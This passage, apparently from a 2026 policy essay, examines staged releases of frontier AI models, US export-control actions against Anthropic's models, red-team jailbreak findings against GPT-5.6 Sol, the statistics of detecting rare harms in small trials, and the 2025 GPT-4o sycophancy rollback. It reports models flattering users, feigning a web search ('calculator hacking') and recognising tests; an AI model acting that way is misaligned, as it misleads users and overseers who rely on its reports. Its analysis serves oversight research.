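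A ban on foreigners was also a poor remedy for a faulty safeguard. An American criminal could use the same jailbreak, while a law-abiding engineer at a European bank would lose access. The ban makes more sense as a precaution against foreign intelligence services, though they might have got round a nationality check by using an American's account.

### Was using Fable an export?

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The government can impose this requirement immediately, without consulting the public. Kessler told the committee that such letters did not need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. The law firm Mayer Brown called the extension of export controls to AI models and access to them unprecedented in *Commerce Department Extends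 Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examined the legal basis for the letter after Bloomberg published it on 16 June. Lutnick had cited a regulation on military-intelligence users from certain countries, including Russia and China, but applied the restriction to everyone who was not a US citizen or lawful resident. He also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

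Under US export rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country can count as exporting it to that person's home country. The dispute was over whether Anthropic's use of Fable to answer a user's question counted as releasing the model. Fable's users never received its weights, architecture or source code. The Commerce Department had said in 2016 that potential access to technology was not a release, and it had treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

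Commerce could reply that a foreign laboratory might ask a model a huge number of questions and train a copy on the answers, a process called distillation. Anthropic itself had warned that Chinese developers were doing this. The essay answered that people can sometimes reconstruct an ordinary program's source code from the finished program, but the rules on releases to foreigners still exclude finished programs.

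Other lawyers disagreed about how weak the government's position was. Lawfare, writing before the legal basis was public, saw "at least a facially plausible legal framework". Gizmodo reported that Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce adviser, thought the letter was so badly drafted that it might not restrict chatbot or API access at all. On 23 June the company Legion Legaltech sued the government over the directive.

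### How the restrictions on Anthropic ended

On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos 5 for organisations listed in an annex to a second letter. Foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic could use it too. He cited "significant progress" in talks, a commitment by Anthropic to work on standards for releases, and an evaluation of "diversion risks", the risk that the model would reach the wrong people. He reserved the right to change the list at any time. Axios could not establish exactly how Anthropic had resolved the original concerns.

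The version with fewer safeguards therefore returned before the one with more. This order is reasonable if the government mainly feared unknown foreign users, since it could vet a short list of organisations but not the public. It is harder to justify as a response to Amazon's technique, because approved users of Mythos 5 could already use stronger cyber abilities without a jailbreak.

Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, again citing an evaluation of diversion risks. By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, though it did not say how many attempts it had tested. The classifier also blocked more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. If Anthropic was right that other models could do the same tasks, these extra blocks inconvenienced honest users while the classifier gave little protection against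 attackers, who could use one of those models instead.

Anthropic also promised more early access to powerful models and their safeguards, staff to help with the government's tests, prompt reports of serious jailbreaks and computing power for research. Lutnick may have lifted the controls because of the classifier, these promises or both. He had set no public target for either in his June letters.

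The government still influenced who got access to Mythos 5 after the controls ended. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to offer the model abroad, but it said on 30 June that it was still coordinating with the government to add domestic and international partners. On 9 July, Quartz (2026) reported that access was still limited to a narrow set of American organisations.

Anthropic complained that the industry had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was, and governments had no agreed standard for when to act. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, it began drafting a scale with four criteria:

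- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond what existing tools can do;
- how many kinds of attack it helps with;
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack;
- how easily someone can find or obtain it.

Based on Anthropic's tests, Amazon's technique would score low on the first criterion but perhaps high on the third, because it needed little more than a request to fix some code. Anthropic's outline included no method for combining the scores, so two people could use the scale and still disagree about whether to withdraw Fable.

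### GPT-5.6 Sol's approved customers

OpenAI limited its preview of GPT-5.6 Sol in response to a government request, not a published order or a known licence requirement. It had shown officials its plans and the model's abilities before the launch. On 24 June, its chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke with Lutnick about the release. According to Techopedia, Lutnick reportedly warned him not to release the model publicly without prior approval. Techopedia also cited a report that OpenAI planned to seek approval customer by customer.

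Accounts differ on how much choice OpenAI had. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) said only that the company had told the government about its partners' participation. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reported OpenAI as saying that the government had to clear customers first. When the preview ended, a source told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the administration had given OpenAI a green light. A White House official disputed this, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decided when and how widely to release models.

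The official was right that the June order required no permission. But Commerce had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models two weeks before the preview began, so OpenAI had good reason to treat a request from Lutnick as more than advice. Kessler made the threat explicit at the July hearing, saying companies now knew that his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they did not follow the order's voluntary path.

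OpenAI announced on 7 July that it would release the model publicly on 9 July, and began widening the preview to users around the world before then. By the time of the announcement, CAISI had tested the model and OpenAI had sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. Altman said that Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross had taken part in the process, and that reviewers had raised concerns for OpenAI to resolve. Neither OpenAI nor the government published those concerns or a standard that the model had to meet.

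### What the GPT-5.6 preview revealed

OpenAI had said the preview would test whether its safeguards limited misuse while letting honest users work normally. The preview lasted 13 days. The account of safeguards in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on the last day, includes no results from the 20 or so partners, such as how many of their requests the safeguards had blocked, how many of those were legitimate, or whether any partner had tried to misuse the model.

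According to the summary in the July card, Sol's cyber safeguards blocked about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models, and users whose requests were blocked could retry them on a weaker model. The summary in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) did not include this point. OpenAI acknowledged that the safeguards would inconvenience some honest users, but did not say whether it had tightened them during the preview or at whose request.

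Most of the published evidence about the safeguards came from red teamers. Four private organisations had begun testing on 3 June and continued for more than a month, and OpenAI said it had dealt with all their findings before the public launch. The preview therefore gave these testers extra time, even if the partners found nothing. OpenAI also ran an automated search for universal jailbreaks. The most effective one initially succeeded on 10% of a set of hacking tasks, but on none after OpenAI added further protections.

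The UK's AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long tasks, such as finding flaws and developing exploits. OpenAI worked to block each jailbreak, but AISI expected more testing to reveal similar ones. Sol also completed AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a company network in 7 of 10 attempts, about as often as the newer version of Mythos that AISI had tested in May.

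By these accounts, the government withdrew Fable over a narrow jailbreak but did not publicly object to the release of Sol, for which testers had repeatedly found universal jailbreaks. However, AISI could see the safeguards' exact rules and how they classified each request, which would help it find jailbreaks that an ordinary attacker might miss. Sol may also have been less dangerous than Fable's underlying model. OpenAI said Sol could not carry out a complete attack on a hardened target without human help. The government may have had good reasons for treating the models differently, but outsiders could not check them without published criteria or test results.

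### The argument over the government's role

Sacks, who by June co-led Trump's council of science and technology advisers, blamed Anthropic for the extra scrutiny. On a podcast, he said its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had come to Washington in April and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon called Mythos". Sacks thought Amodei had caused too much alarm, but accepted that the warning about the model's abilities was partly true.

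The Pentagon had already designated Anthropic a national security risk after the company objected to the use of AI in war, and Anthropic had sued. This dispute could explain why the administration sent Anthropic an order but made a request of OpenAI. It cannot explain the whole policy, because officials restricted OpenAI's model too.

The government also had a financial reason to care about OpenAI's commercial success. While Commerce was reviewing GPT-5.6 Sol, Trump was discussing the idea of government stakes in leading AI companies, and Altman said on 9 July that talks about a stake in OpenAI were continuing. There is no public evidence that these talks affected the review.

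OpenAI complied with the government's request but said this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users, businesses and cyber defenders. It called the preview a short-term step towards a repeatable process for future releases. The objection about defenders applied even more to the shutdown of Mythos 5, because organisations using that model to repair their software lost access for two weeks.

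Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted Congress to create a transparent and fair process based on technical facts. It argued that if every narrow jailbreak justified a recall, developers would have to stop releasing almost all advanced models. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman from Massachusetts, also objected that political appointees were deciding company by company who could use new models, without a law, a process or oversight.

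At the July hearing, members of both parties questioned whether Commerce should rely on private letters and enforcement instead of making general rules. Kessler expected the government to develop more rules on the release of advanced models, but said he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

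## How much a small phase can detect

About 20 partners tried GPT-5.6 Sol before its public release, about 200 people tried DALL·E 2 in its first phase, and about 300 artists tried the first Sora. Whether a group that small runs into a given problem depends partly on the group's size and how common the problem is. Suppose a problem affects a share p of all users, and a developer admits n of them at random. Each admitted user has a 1 − p chance of avoiding the problem, so the chance that all n avoid it is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that it affects at least one of them is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

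| Users in the phase | Problem affects 1 user in 10 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88% | 18% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 200 | Over 99.9% | 87% | 18% | 2% |
| 300 | Over 99.9% | 95% | 26% | 3% |
| 16,000 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 80% |

The last row is the size Be My Eyes' trial of GPT-4 had reached by September 2023. A problem that affects one user in 10,000 would probably not occur in any one of the smaller groups, but it would affect about 100 people in a million.

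### The rule of three

Developers more often need to answer the reverse question of how common a problem could still be if it never appeared during a phase. Surgeons face the same question when they report a run of operations without a death. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, 1995) explained a shortcut for them, which comes from solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, where p is the true rate of the event and n is the number of cases. For more than about 30 cases, p is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. If the true rate were higher than 3/n, the chance of seeing no events in n cases would be less than 5%.

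This is the rule of three, which Eypasch took from the statistician Hanley. For published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had died or lost a limb from an injured blood vessel, the rule gave upper limits on the risk from 4 in 1,000 to 12 in 100, depending on the size of the series.

If none of Sora's 300 artists had been malicious, the upper limit on the share of malicious users would be 3/300, or 1% (10,000 in a million). If all 500,000 of the artists' requests had been harmless, the upper limit on the share of harmful requests would be 3/500,000, or 6 in a million.

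The second figure wrongly treats every request as an independent test. An artist who made 1,700 requests had much the same intentions each time, and a person who wants to make deepfakes may send hundreds of harmful requests while most people send none. As evidence about users' intentions, the 500,000 requests are therefore closer to 300 observations. A million users as busy as the artists would make about 1.7 billion requests, and at a rate of 6 in a million, about 10,000 of those would be harmful. But if 10,000 of those users were malicious and sent 100 harmful requests each, there would be a million harmful requests.

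The number of requests is more useful for a fault that occurs more or less at random, regardless of who is using the model. Even then, 300 professional artists will make similar requests.

*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a paper on drug safety, points out that the rule also works for subgroups. Sora's artists came from more than 60 countries, so they averaged at most about five per country. The shortcut is too rough for five people, but the full formula gives an upper limit of 45%, so OpenAI could have learned almost nothing about misuse in any one country from a clean record.

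Winkler, Smith and Fryback argue in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that using an upper limit as a best guess, in order to be cautious, can backfire when the number goes into a later decision. They argue that it is better to combine the new data with what people already know. Suppose a developer had watched 1,000 similar users of an earlier model and caught one misusing it. After 300 more users with no misuse, a reasonable estimate would be 1 in 1,300, or about 770 in a million, far below the upper limit of 10,000 in a million. This estimate depends on the earlier users being similar to the public that the developer is about to admit, which is often the weakest assumption.

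### Why invited users reveal less than the formula suggests

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, give two reasons why a small beta test can miss failures: it is smaller in scale than the full release, and its users may ask for different things from later users. The formula accounts for the difference in scale but assumes that both groups ask for the same kinds of things.

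Developers usually choose early users because they seem trustworthy. If 1% of the public would misuse a model, a random group of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one misuser. If vetting keeps out nine in ten misusers, the chance falls to 26%. If the developer's detectors then catch only half of those who get in, the chance of finding one is 14%. Early users may also behave better than they would later because they can lose access. This is one reason DALL·E 2's low violation rate was weak evidence about the wider public.

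A developer also has to look for the right thing. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to assessing the harms of medical treatments, advises readers of a study that found no harm to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for it, how many patients they studied, and for how long.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, a random group of 300 users would have a 19% chance of including at least one such user in a week, and a developer would need about 4,300 users for a 95% chance. The developer would then have to recognise the signs and check how the model had responded. OpenAI said these conversations were so rare that small differences in measurement could change its figures considerably.

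Some harm happens where the developer cannot see it. In Sora's system card, OpenAI gave the example of a protest video, which could be legitimate creative work or, if someone presents it elsewhere as a real event, disinformation. The request and the video may be the same in both cases, so checking every request from the artists would not have shown which was which.

Other harms take time to appear. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a New York Times investigation, that OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month. On average, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes. This doesn't show that heavy use caused those outcomes, since unhappy people may also talk to a chatbot more. But a ten-day preview could not have revealed the pattern, just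 as testers who asked Bing's chatbot one or two questions could not have seen what happened in its long conversations.

### What small phases detect well

Small groups are good at finding common faults. If a fault affects one user in ten, there is a 96% chance that at least one of 30 random users will run into it, so a developer gains little by waiting for thousands more.

Small phases also work when the developer picks people for whom the fault is common. Suppose one person in 1,000 needs a model for a particular task, and the model fails one in five of those people. The chance that it fails at least one person is about 4% among 200 random users, but 99% among 20 people who all need it for that task. Be My Eyes' blind testers were useful for this reason.

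Deliberately attacking a model raises the odds of finding a weakness further. Sora's red teamers checked about 15,000 generations, while the artists made 500,000 requests. If a weakness would come up in one ordinary request in a million, the artists had about a 39% chance of triggering it. If one in 1,000 of the red teamers' attempts would trigger it, they were almost certain to do so. Their attempts were not independent either, but this improved their chances because, according to OpenAI, they learned over many attempts which words set off the safeguards and then tried others.

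Testers who attack a safeguard can show that it fails, but not how often the public will exploit the failure. The UK's AISI found jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 Sol within hours. OpenAI learned from this what to fix, but very little about how many customers would look for jailbreaks.

### Learning more without admitting more people

A developer can get more information from a small sample by asking the model each question many times. A question that seems harmless after one answer may produce a dangerous answer once in 1,000 attempts. Jones and colleagues measured the probability of such answers to questions about making dangerous chemical and biological substances. They found that the highest probabilities rose in a regular way as the number of questions grew. They therefore fitted a line to the ten highest on a transformed scale and extended it to much larger numbers of questions.

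The method used 900 questions to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, and 86% of these forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the actual risk. Across all tests of this kind, it underestimated the risk in 34% of cases. It also assumes that later questions resemble earlier ones, so it helps with the problem of scale but not with the choice of users.

OpenAI has tried replaying old conversations instead. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took users' past conversations with one model, had its successor write the next reply, and used another model to grade the results. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. When the rate of some misbehaviour changed by at least half between models, the replay predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time.

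The replay was less good at predicting the rates themselves. For GPT-5.4, it did no better overall than assuming the rates would stay the same as the previous model's. Its worst error was on "calculator hacking", in which a model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2. This fault had first appeared with GPT-5.1, though, and the researchers found that a replay would have exposed it before that model's release.

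The study also shows why one occurrence of a fault is often not enough to detect it. Williams and colleagues assumed that their automated audit would reliably notice a new kind of fault only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten unknown kinds. With about 700,000 replies, they could therefore expect to catch only faults that appeared in about 0.003% of replies or more, almost seven times the limit from the rule of three. If a developer needed ten affected users to see a pattern, a phase of 300 people would reliably expose only faults that affect about 5% of users or more.

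Even a million replayed conversations would have only about a 10% chance of containing a failure that occurs once in 10 million. Developers also still need real users to learn what people will do with a new feature, because old conversations can't show that. Real use has another advantage over laboratory tests, because a model may recognise a test and behave differently. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to pick out tests, it identified at least 98.9% of the traditional ones and wrongly labelled only 5.4% of real conversations as tests.

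### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI ran a small trial and received a warning from expert testers before it released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning too eager to flatter and agree with people. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

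OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their answers and making high-scoring answers more likely. For this update it added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. It also made changes to memory and added fresher data. Each change looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI thought together they had weakened the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Three kinds of check gave OpenAI different answers:

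- Offline tests, which use fixed sets of questions, generally looked good. None of those required for a launch measured sycophancy.
- Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off.
- In an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares them with the rest, people seemed to like the update.

Staff called the winning version HH. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily. OpenAI put these results ahead of the testers' impressions and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

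Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI said its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. If they are right, OpenAI overruled a more specific warning than it admitted.

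Users began complaining right away. When one mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. It changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

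The trial was probably large enough, since flattery was common enough for a few hundred people to encounter it many times. But the trial measured whether people liked the answers and came back. People like flattery, so it improved the results, and a larger trial would have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion. Similar feedback had already encouraged the flattery during training.

Wide release did not guarantee detection either. OpenAI went back to a version called GG, which it had released in late March, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was one of "the last couple of" updates that Altman acknowledged were too sycophantic. Since March, OpenAI's leaders had been getting strange emails from people who believed ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. The company's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not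 yet for signs of psychological distress. The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. We can't tell from these cases how often the chatbot caused or worsened a crisis, but OpenAI could not have told from its own monitoring at the time either.

OpenAI promised to treat faults such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. It said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and announce even subtle updates. Willison (2025), who had found the company's first explanation "relatively thin", compared the later one to a good report on a technical outage. In October OpenAI added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to its standard tests for new models.

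OpenAI's promise to block launches on experts' judgment most directly addresses what went wrong in April. The company also said it might sometimes add an alpha phase for volunteers. Volunteers can explain what bothers them, which users can't do with a thumbs-up rating, but they may not be typical of the people most likely to be harmed by a chatbot.

Commercial pressure to please users continued. In October 2025 Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, told staff that the company's newer, safer model was not connecting with users. He linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

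## What the record implies for phases run by a regulator

When OpenAI tested its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, it chose what to measure, read the results and decided whether to release the update. A regulator could take over any of these jobs. In an official phase, a public body would set or approve the rules on who may use a model, with which features and for how long, and would decide when to widen access. The government-approved access of June 2026 came close to this, but officials improvised it through private letters and requests. Evidence about a more deliberate version has to come mostly from phases that developers ran themselves.

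### Criteria and deadlines

OpenAI said it expanded access to GPT-3 and DALL·E 2 because it had gained confidence in its safeguards, but it never said beforehand what result would have made it wait. Anyone who sets a criterion after seeing the results can choose one they already meet, so a regulator should publish its criteria before a phase begins. It should also tie each one to a specific test, because people can interpret the same wording differently. OpenAI defined its "Critical" cybersecurity level before it gave GPT-6 Astra that rating, but it and the outside evaluator Irregular may have meant different things by a "hardened" target.

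The criterion also determines how large the phase must be. By the rule of three, a regulator needs about 3,000 randomly chosen users, with no cases among them, to show that a problem affects fewer than one user in 1,000. Finding no cases among twenty partners could only rule out rates above about 14%.

The regulator also has to fix the length of the phase. Suppose a model causes too many violations but has a 5% chance of causing none in any given week. If the regulator expands access after the first week without a violation, the model has about a 40% chance of passing within ten weeks.

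Fixed criteria can miss harms nobody expected. OpenAI's required tests missed GPT-4o's sycophancy, and a regulator's might have too. Gipiškis and colleagues designed their catalogue of risks partly as a checklist for such cases, but warn that it is incomplete. A regulator could treat its criteria as a minimum and keep the right to delay an expansion over a new problem, as long as it published the reason. Officials could abuse this right, but they would have even more freedom with no criteria at all.

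Someone also has to decide how much harm is acceptable, which is partly a moral question. Gipiškis and colleagues argue that, under the EU's AI Act, a developer's safety engineers and managers should find out what society as a whole accepts rather than settle the question alone. Engineers in older industries can sometimes look up a limit in a technical standard that legislators have approved, but those working on the newest AI models cannot. The first regulator to run a phase would therefore probably have to set its own limits.

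A limited phase also needs an end date, or it may continue without a decision, as Voice Engine's did. A regulator could commit to deciding within, say, 90 days and to explaining any renewal publicly.

It is harder to say what should happen if the deadline passes without a decision. If access widens automatically, a developer can gain by withholding evidence until time runs out, but if the model has to be withdrawn, officials can end a product by doing nothing. Automatic expansion seems better for most models, provided that the deadline is paused while the developer owes the regulator information. For a model with dangerous hacking abilities, or one whose weights the developer plans to publish, it would be safer to keep the limits and let the developer appeal.

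### Choosing the users

Developers usually begin with people they trust, but the most informative testers have often been those especially likely to find faults, such as the UK's AISI and blind users of Be My Eyes. A phase run by a regulator should therefore include both skilled attackers and people the model's faults would hurt.

Admitting real criminals would be reckless, so a regulator would have to hire testers to imitate them. Finding the people who are harmed is harder, because many of them, like the families of people depicted in Sora videos, may not be users. A regulator could show such people sample outputs and the proposed rules before a phase begins, then take complaints from non-users during it. Because anyone could complain, officials could still hear objections even if they had consulted only people who agreed with them.

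A regulator could fill the remaining places by drawing lots among applicants, which would make its estimates of rare problems more reliable. A lottery would also give a small security firm the same chance of early access as CrowdStrike. This could work for an image generator, but it would be a mistake for a model like Claude Mythos Preview, because one malicious user could do great damage with it.

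### Counts, logs and critics

A useful report on a phase would give the regulator the number of users and requests, how many requests the developer checked, how many violations it confirmed and how many legitimate requests it blocked. A regulator cannot judge a phase if the developer only gives an assurance that it went well, or reports a violation rate without the totals, as OpenAI did for DALL·E 2.

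Requiring developers to report how many violations they find would give them a reason to look less hard, since a company that checks fewer requests finds fewer violations. A regulator could correct for this by having testers send forbidden requests. If they send 200 and the developer detects 120, the detection rate is 60%, so 30 confirmed violations by real users would suggest about 50 in total. This works only if the test requests resemble the real ones. Publishing counts need not help attackers much, since Anthropic gave totals for the flaws found in Project Glasswing without describing the unpatched ones.

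Someone outside the company should also read the logs. A developer's investigators may not look for the right problems, as when OpenAI's investigators overlooked psychological distress among ChatGPT's users. Companies can also ignore warnings from their staff. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, cites a New York Times report that OpenAI disregarded employees' concerns about its models' cybersecurity. This happened months before a hack of the AI company Hugging Face, over which OpenAI now faces a class action. Companies would find it harder to ignore an outside reader with a duty to report problems.

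Reading logs is a serious threat to privacy. People tell chatbots about their illnesses and marriages, and a government that reads these conversations to check a model's safety could also use them to watch its critics. An independent auditor could instead read a sample on the developer's computers, with names removed, and give the regulator only counts and anonymised examples, but a conversation may reveal who wrote it even without a name. Users in a limited phase can at least agree to have their conversations read before they join, though some will then behave more carefully.

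Testers need to be free to publish evidence of a model's faults, as DALL·E 2's users did. A regulator could forbid developers from expelling testers for criticism. It would have to allow some secrecy, because attackers can use a published jailbreak, but it could limit that secrecy to a fixed period, such as the 90 days customary for software flaws. The protection should also cover criticism of the regulator, whose officials may not want to hear about faults in a model they approved.

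### Reversals and rivals

A regulator that can reverse an expansion could correct a mistake about a hosted model, but it must make its final decision on releasing weights before they are published.

The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is a good argument against giving officials this power. The Commerce Department acted on evidence that an outside expert disputed, and defenders lost access to Mythos 5 for two weeks. A law could limit such damage by requiring the regulator to choose the narrowest remedy that would work, give its reasons promptly and allow a quick appeal. Microsoft's cap on the length of Bing's conversations was a narrow remedy.

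Before restricting a model, a regulator should check what other models can do, as Anthropic did in the Fable 5 case. If four in five would-be attackers can switch to an equivalent model, restricting the first one prevents at most a fifth of their attacks, while all its honest users lose access.

Unlike a developer, a regulator can apply the same limits to every company in its jurisdiction, but it can do little about foreign companies or weights that people have already downloaded. If officials judge each model only against its rivals, every developer can cite another company's model to defend its own, and the least careful company sets the standard for all. Officials could reduce this problem by running the same tests on models that the public can already use. But if the tests show that a rival's model has the same ability, and the regulator cannot restrict it too, the original restriction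 is hard to justify.

### How a regulator differs from a developer

A developer earns money by releasing a model, so it has a reason to keep phases short. Officials take the blame if a model they approved does harm, but few people will blame them if its benefits arrive a year late. A phase run by a regulator is therefore more likely to last too long, which makes an end date more important for a regulator than for a developer. Governments can have commercial interests too, such as the stake in OpenAI that the US government was discussing in July 2026.

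A regulator also knows less about the model than its developer does. Duball reported that in September 2026 Trump told reporters it was "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models". AISI's success against GPT-5.6 Sol suggests that he overstated the difficulty, but AISI had inside information about the safeguards. A regulator without a legal right to such information would depend on the developer's goodwill to get it.

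OpenAI could give 200 people it trusted access to DALL·E 2 without explaining its choices to anyone it left out. A public body usually has to treat similar applicants alike, give reasons for refusing them and hear appeals. It would need published entry rules or a lottery, and either would take longer to organise than inviting people it already knew.

A regulator would also be slower to change the rules. Microsoft and OpenAI changed theirs for Bing and Sora 2 within days, but an agency that has to consult the public first might need months. Legislators are slower still. House Speaker Mike Johnson said a House task force's AI proposals had been "rendered obsolete", which Duball attributes partly to advances in the technology.

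A regulator could let developers tighten their rules immediately and require approval only for loosening them. Tightening can hurt people, as blind users found when Be My Eyes blocked every photograph that contained a face, so officials should review tightened rules afterwards.

### The case against official phases

Even a well-designed phase run by a regulator would keep a useful model from people who need it, as Be My Eyes' trial and Project Glasswing did. Officials can easily overlook what these people lose, because the people themselves seldom know what the delayed tool would have done for them. A regulator could estimate the losses and admit people with the greatest need first, but everyone else would still have to wait.

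Early access is also worth money, so companies will lobby for it, and a government that chooses the customers can reward its friends. Developers have favourites too, but a customer refused by OpenAI can try Google. If the government refuses, there may be no legal alternative. Lotteries, published rules and appeals would make favouritism harder to hide, though officials could still write the rules to suit particular companies.

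A phase run by a regulator would also have missed some of the problems that developers missed. A regulator that judged the GPT-4o update by how much users liked it would have made the same mistake as OpenAI. For other problems, such as the dispute over Sora 2's copyright rules, consultation would be quicker than any trial.

Given these costs, official phases seem worthwhile only where a mistake would be severe or hard to undo, such as publishing the weights of a model with strong hacking abilities. For an ordinary chatbot update, a regulator could get much of the benefit without delaying the release by requiring the developer to publish its counts and protect its testers.

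### Proposals for public control of access

Toh and Jain want regulating bodies, not developers, to decide who may use each AI system. Their Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM) has three tiers:

- Tier 1, for learning, contains deliberately limited systems that anyone may use anonymously and whose weights can be public.
- Tier 2, for research and development, contains stronger systems, with identity checks and monitoring that increase with capability.
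- Tier 3 contains the most capable systems, which only vetted organisations may use. Developers log their use and do not publish the weights.

Regulators would rate each system from 1 to 3 on its capability, its autonomy, the consequences of failure in its field, and its declared use and safety record. The system's tier would be the highest of these four ratings. A tutoring program that rated 2 for capability and 1 for everything else would go into Tier 2. An AI agent that can work for long periods with authority to act outside its own system could move towards Tier 3 even if its capability alone suggested Tier 2.

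Toh and Jain consider three ways to assign tiers. Developers could do it quickly, but nobody would check their work. Thresholds set in law would be imprecise and slow to change. Toh and Jain prefer an independent evaluation body, such as a national AI safety institute, with an international body to publish common criteria.

Toh and Jain state that MAIAM is "not a graduated release model". The closest it comes to a phase is a provisional assignment, in which a system not yet shown to be safe goes into the next tier up until its developer supplies the evidence. They set no time limit and do not specify how much evidence would be enough, so a provisional restriction could last as long as Voice Engine's partner phase.

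The formula for access could still guide a phased rollout. X is the breadth of access, from 0 for none to 1 for unrestricted, anonymous downloads. The regulator permits the largest X at which the expected risk stays within a limit, R_max. The risk depends on what the system can do and on how much control remains after release, and that control falls as X rises.

Nobody can calculate this risk reliably for a new model. A regulator could instead start with a small X, estimate the risk from what happens, and raise X only while the upper limit of its estimate stays below R_max. Toh and Jain do not propose this, but it would replace some of the guesswork in assigning a tier.

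Tier 3 would be much stricter than current practice. OpenAI offers GPT-6 Astra to the public with cyber safeguards, whereas MAIAM would probably reserve such a model for vetted organisations. Toh and Jain accept that their scheme would concentrate capability in fewer hands, and that some weights would leak or come from developers outside it. Tier 3 also covers systems "at or near the frontier". If regulators took this literally, a model could leave the tier when better ones appeared, despite being just as dangerous as before.

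The voluntary framework that the US government completed in August 2026, under Trump's June order, puts less under public control. *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026) describes a 30-day testing window, trusted partners and a classified threshold, much as the order had planned. The framework allows something like an official phase, but only for companies that choose to take part.

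*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft that senators considered in September. It would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. The power to block models could support phased releases run by a regulator if officials could also approve a model for limited use. Otherwise, they could only allow its release to everyone or block it entirely.

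Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the Senate's bipartisan talks had stalled by 29 September. Two days later, Senator Mark Warner promised to keep pursuing a bill that a Republican objection had blocked, according to Belmore (2026) in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (his preferred name for AI in general). *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. The companies agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment (whether a model behaves as its developer intends) and to give oversight staff enough authority. They also agreed to outside audits and to reviews by an independent board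 committee.

Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but Duball noted that the White House had announced no way to enforce it. The vice president praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the terms partly as "police yourselves".

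The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the White House announced several after meeting the companies, with SpaceX now listed instead of xAI. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, gives these dates:

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
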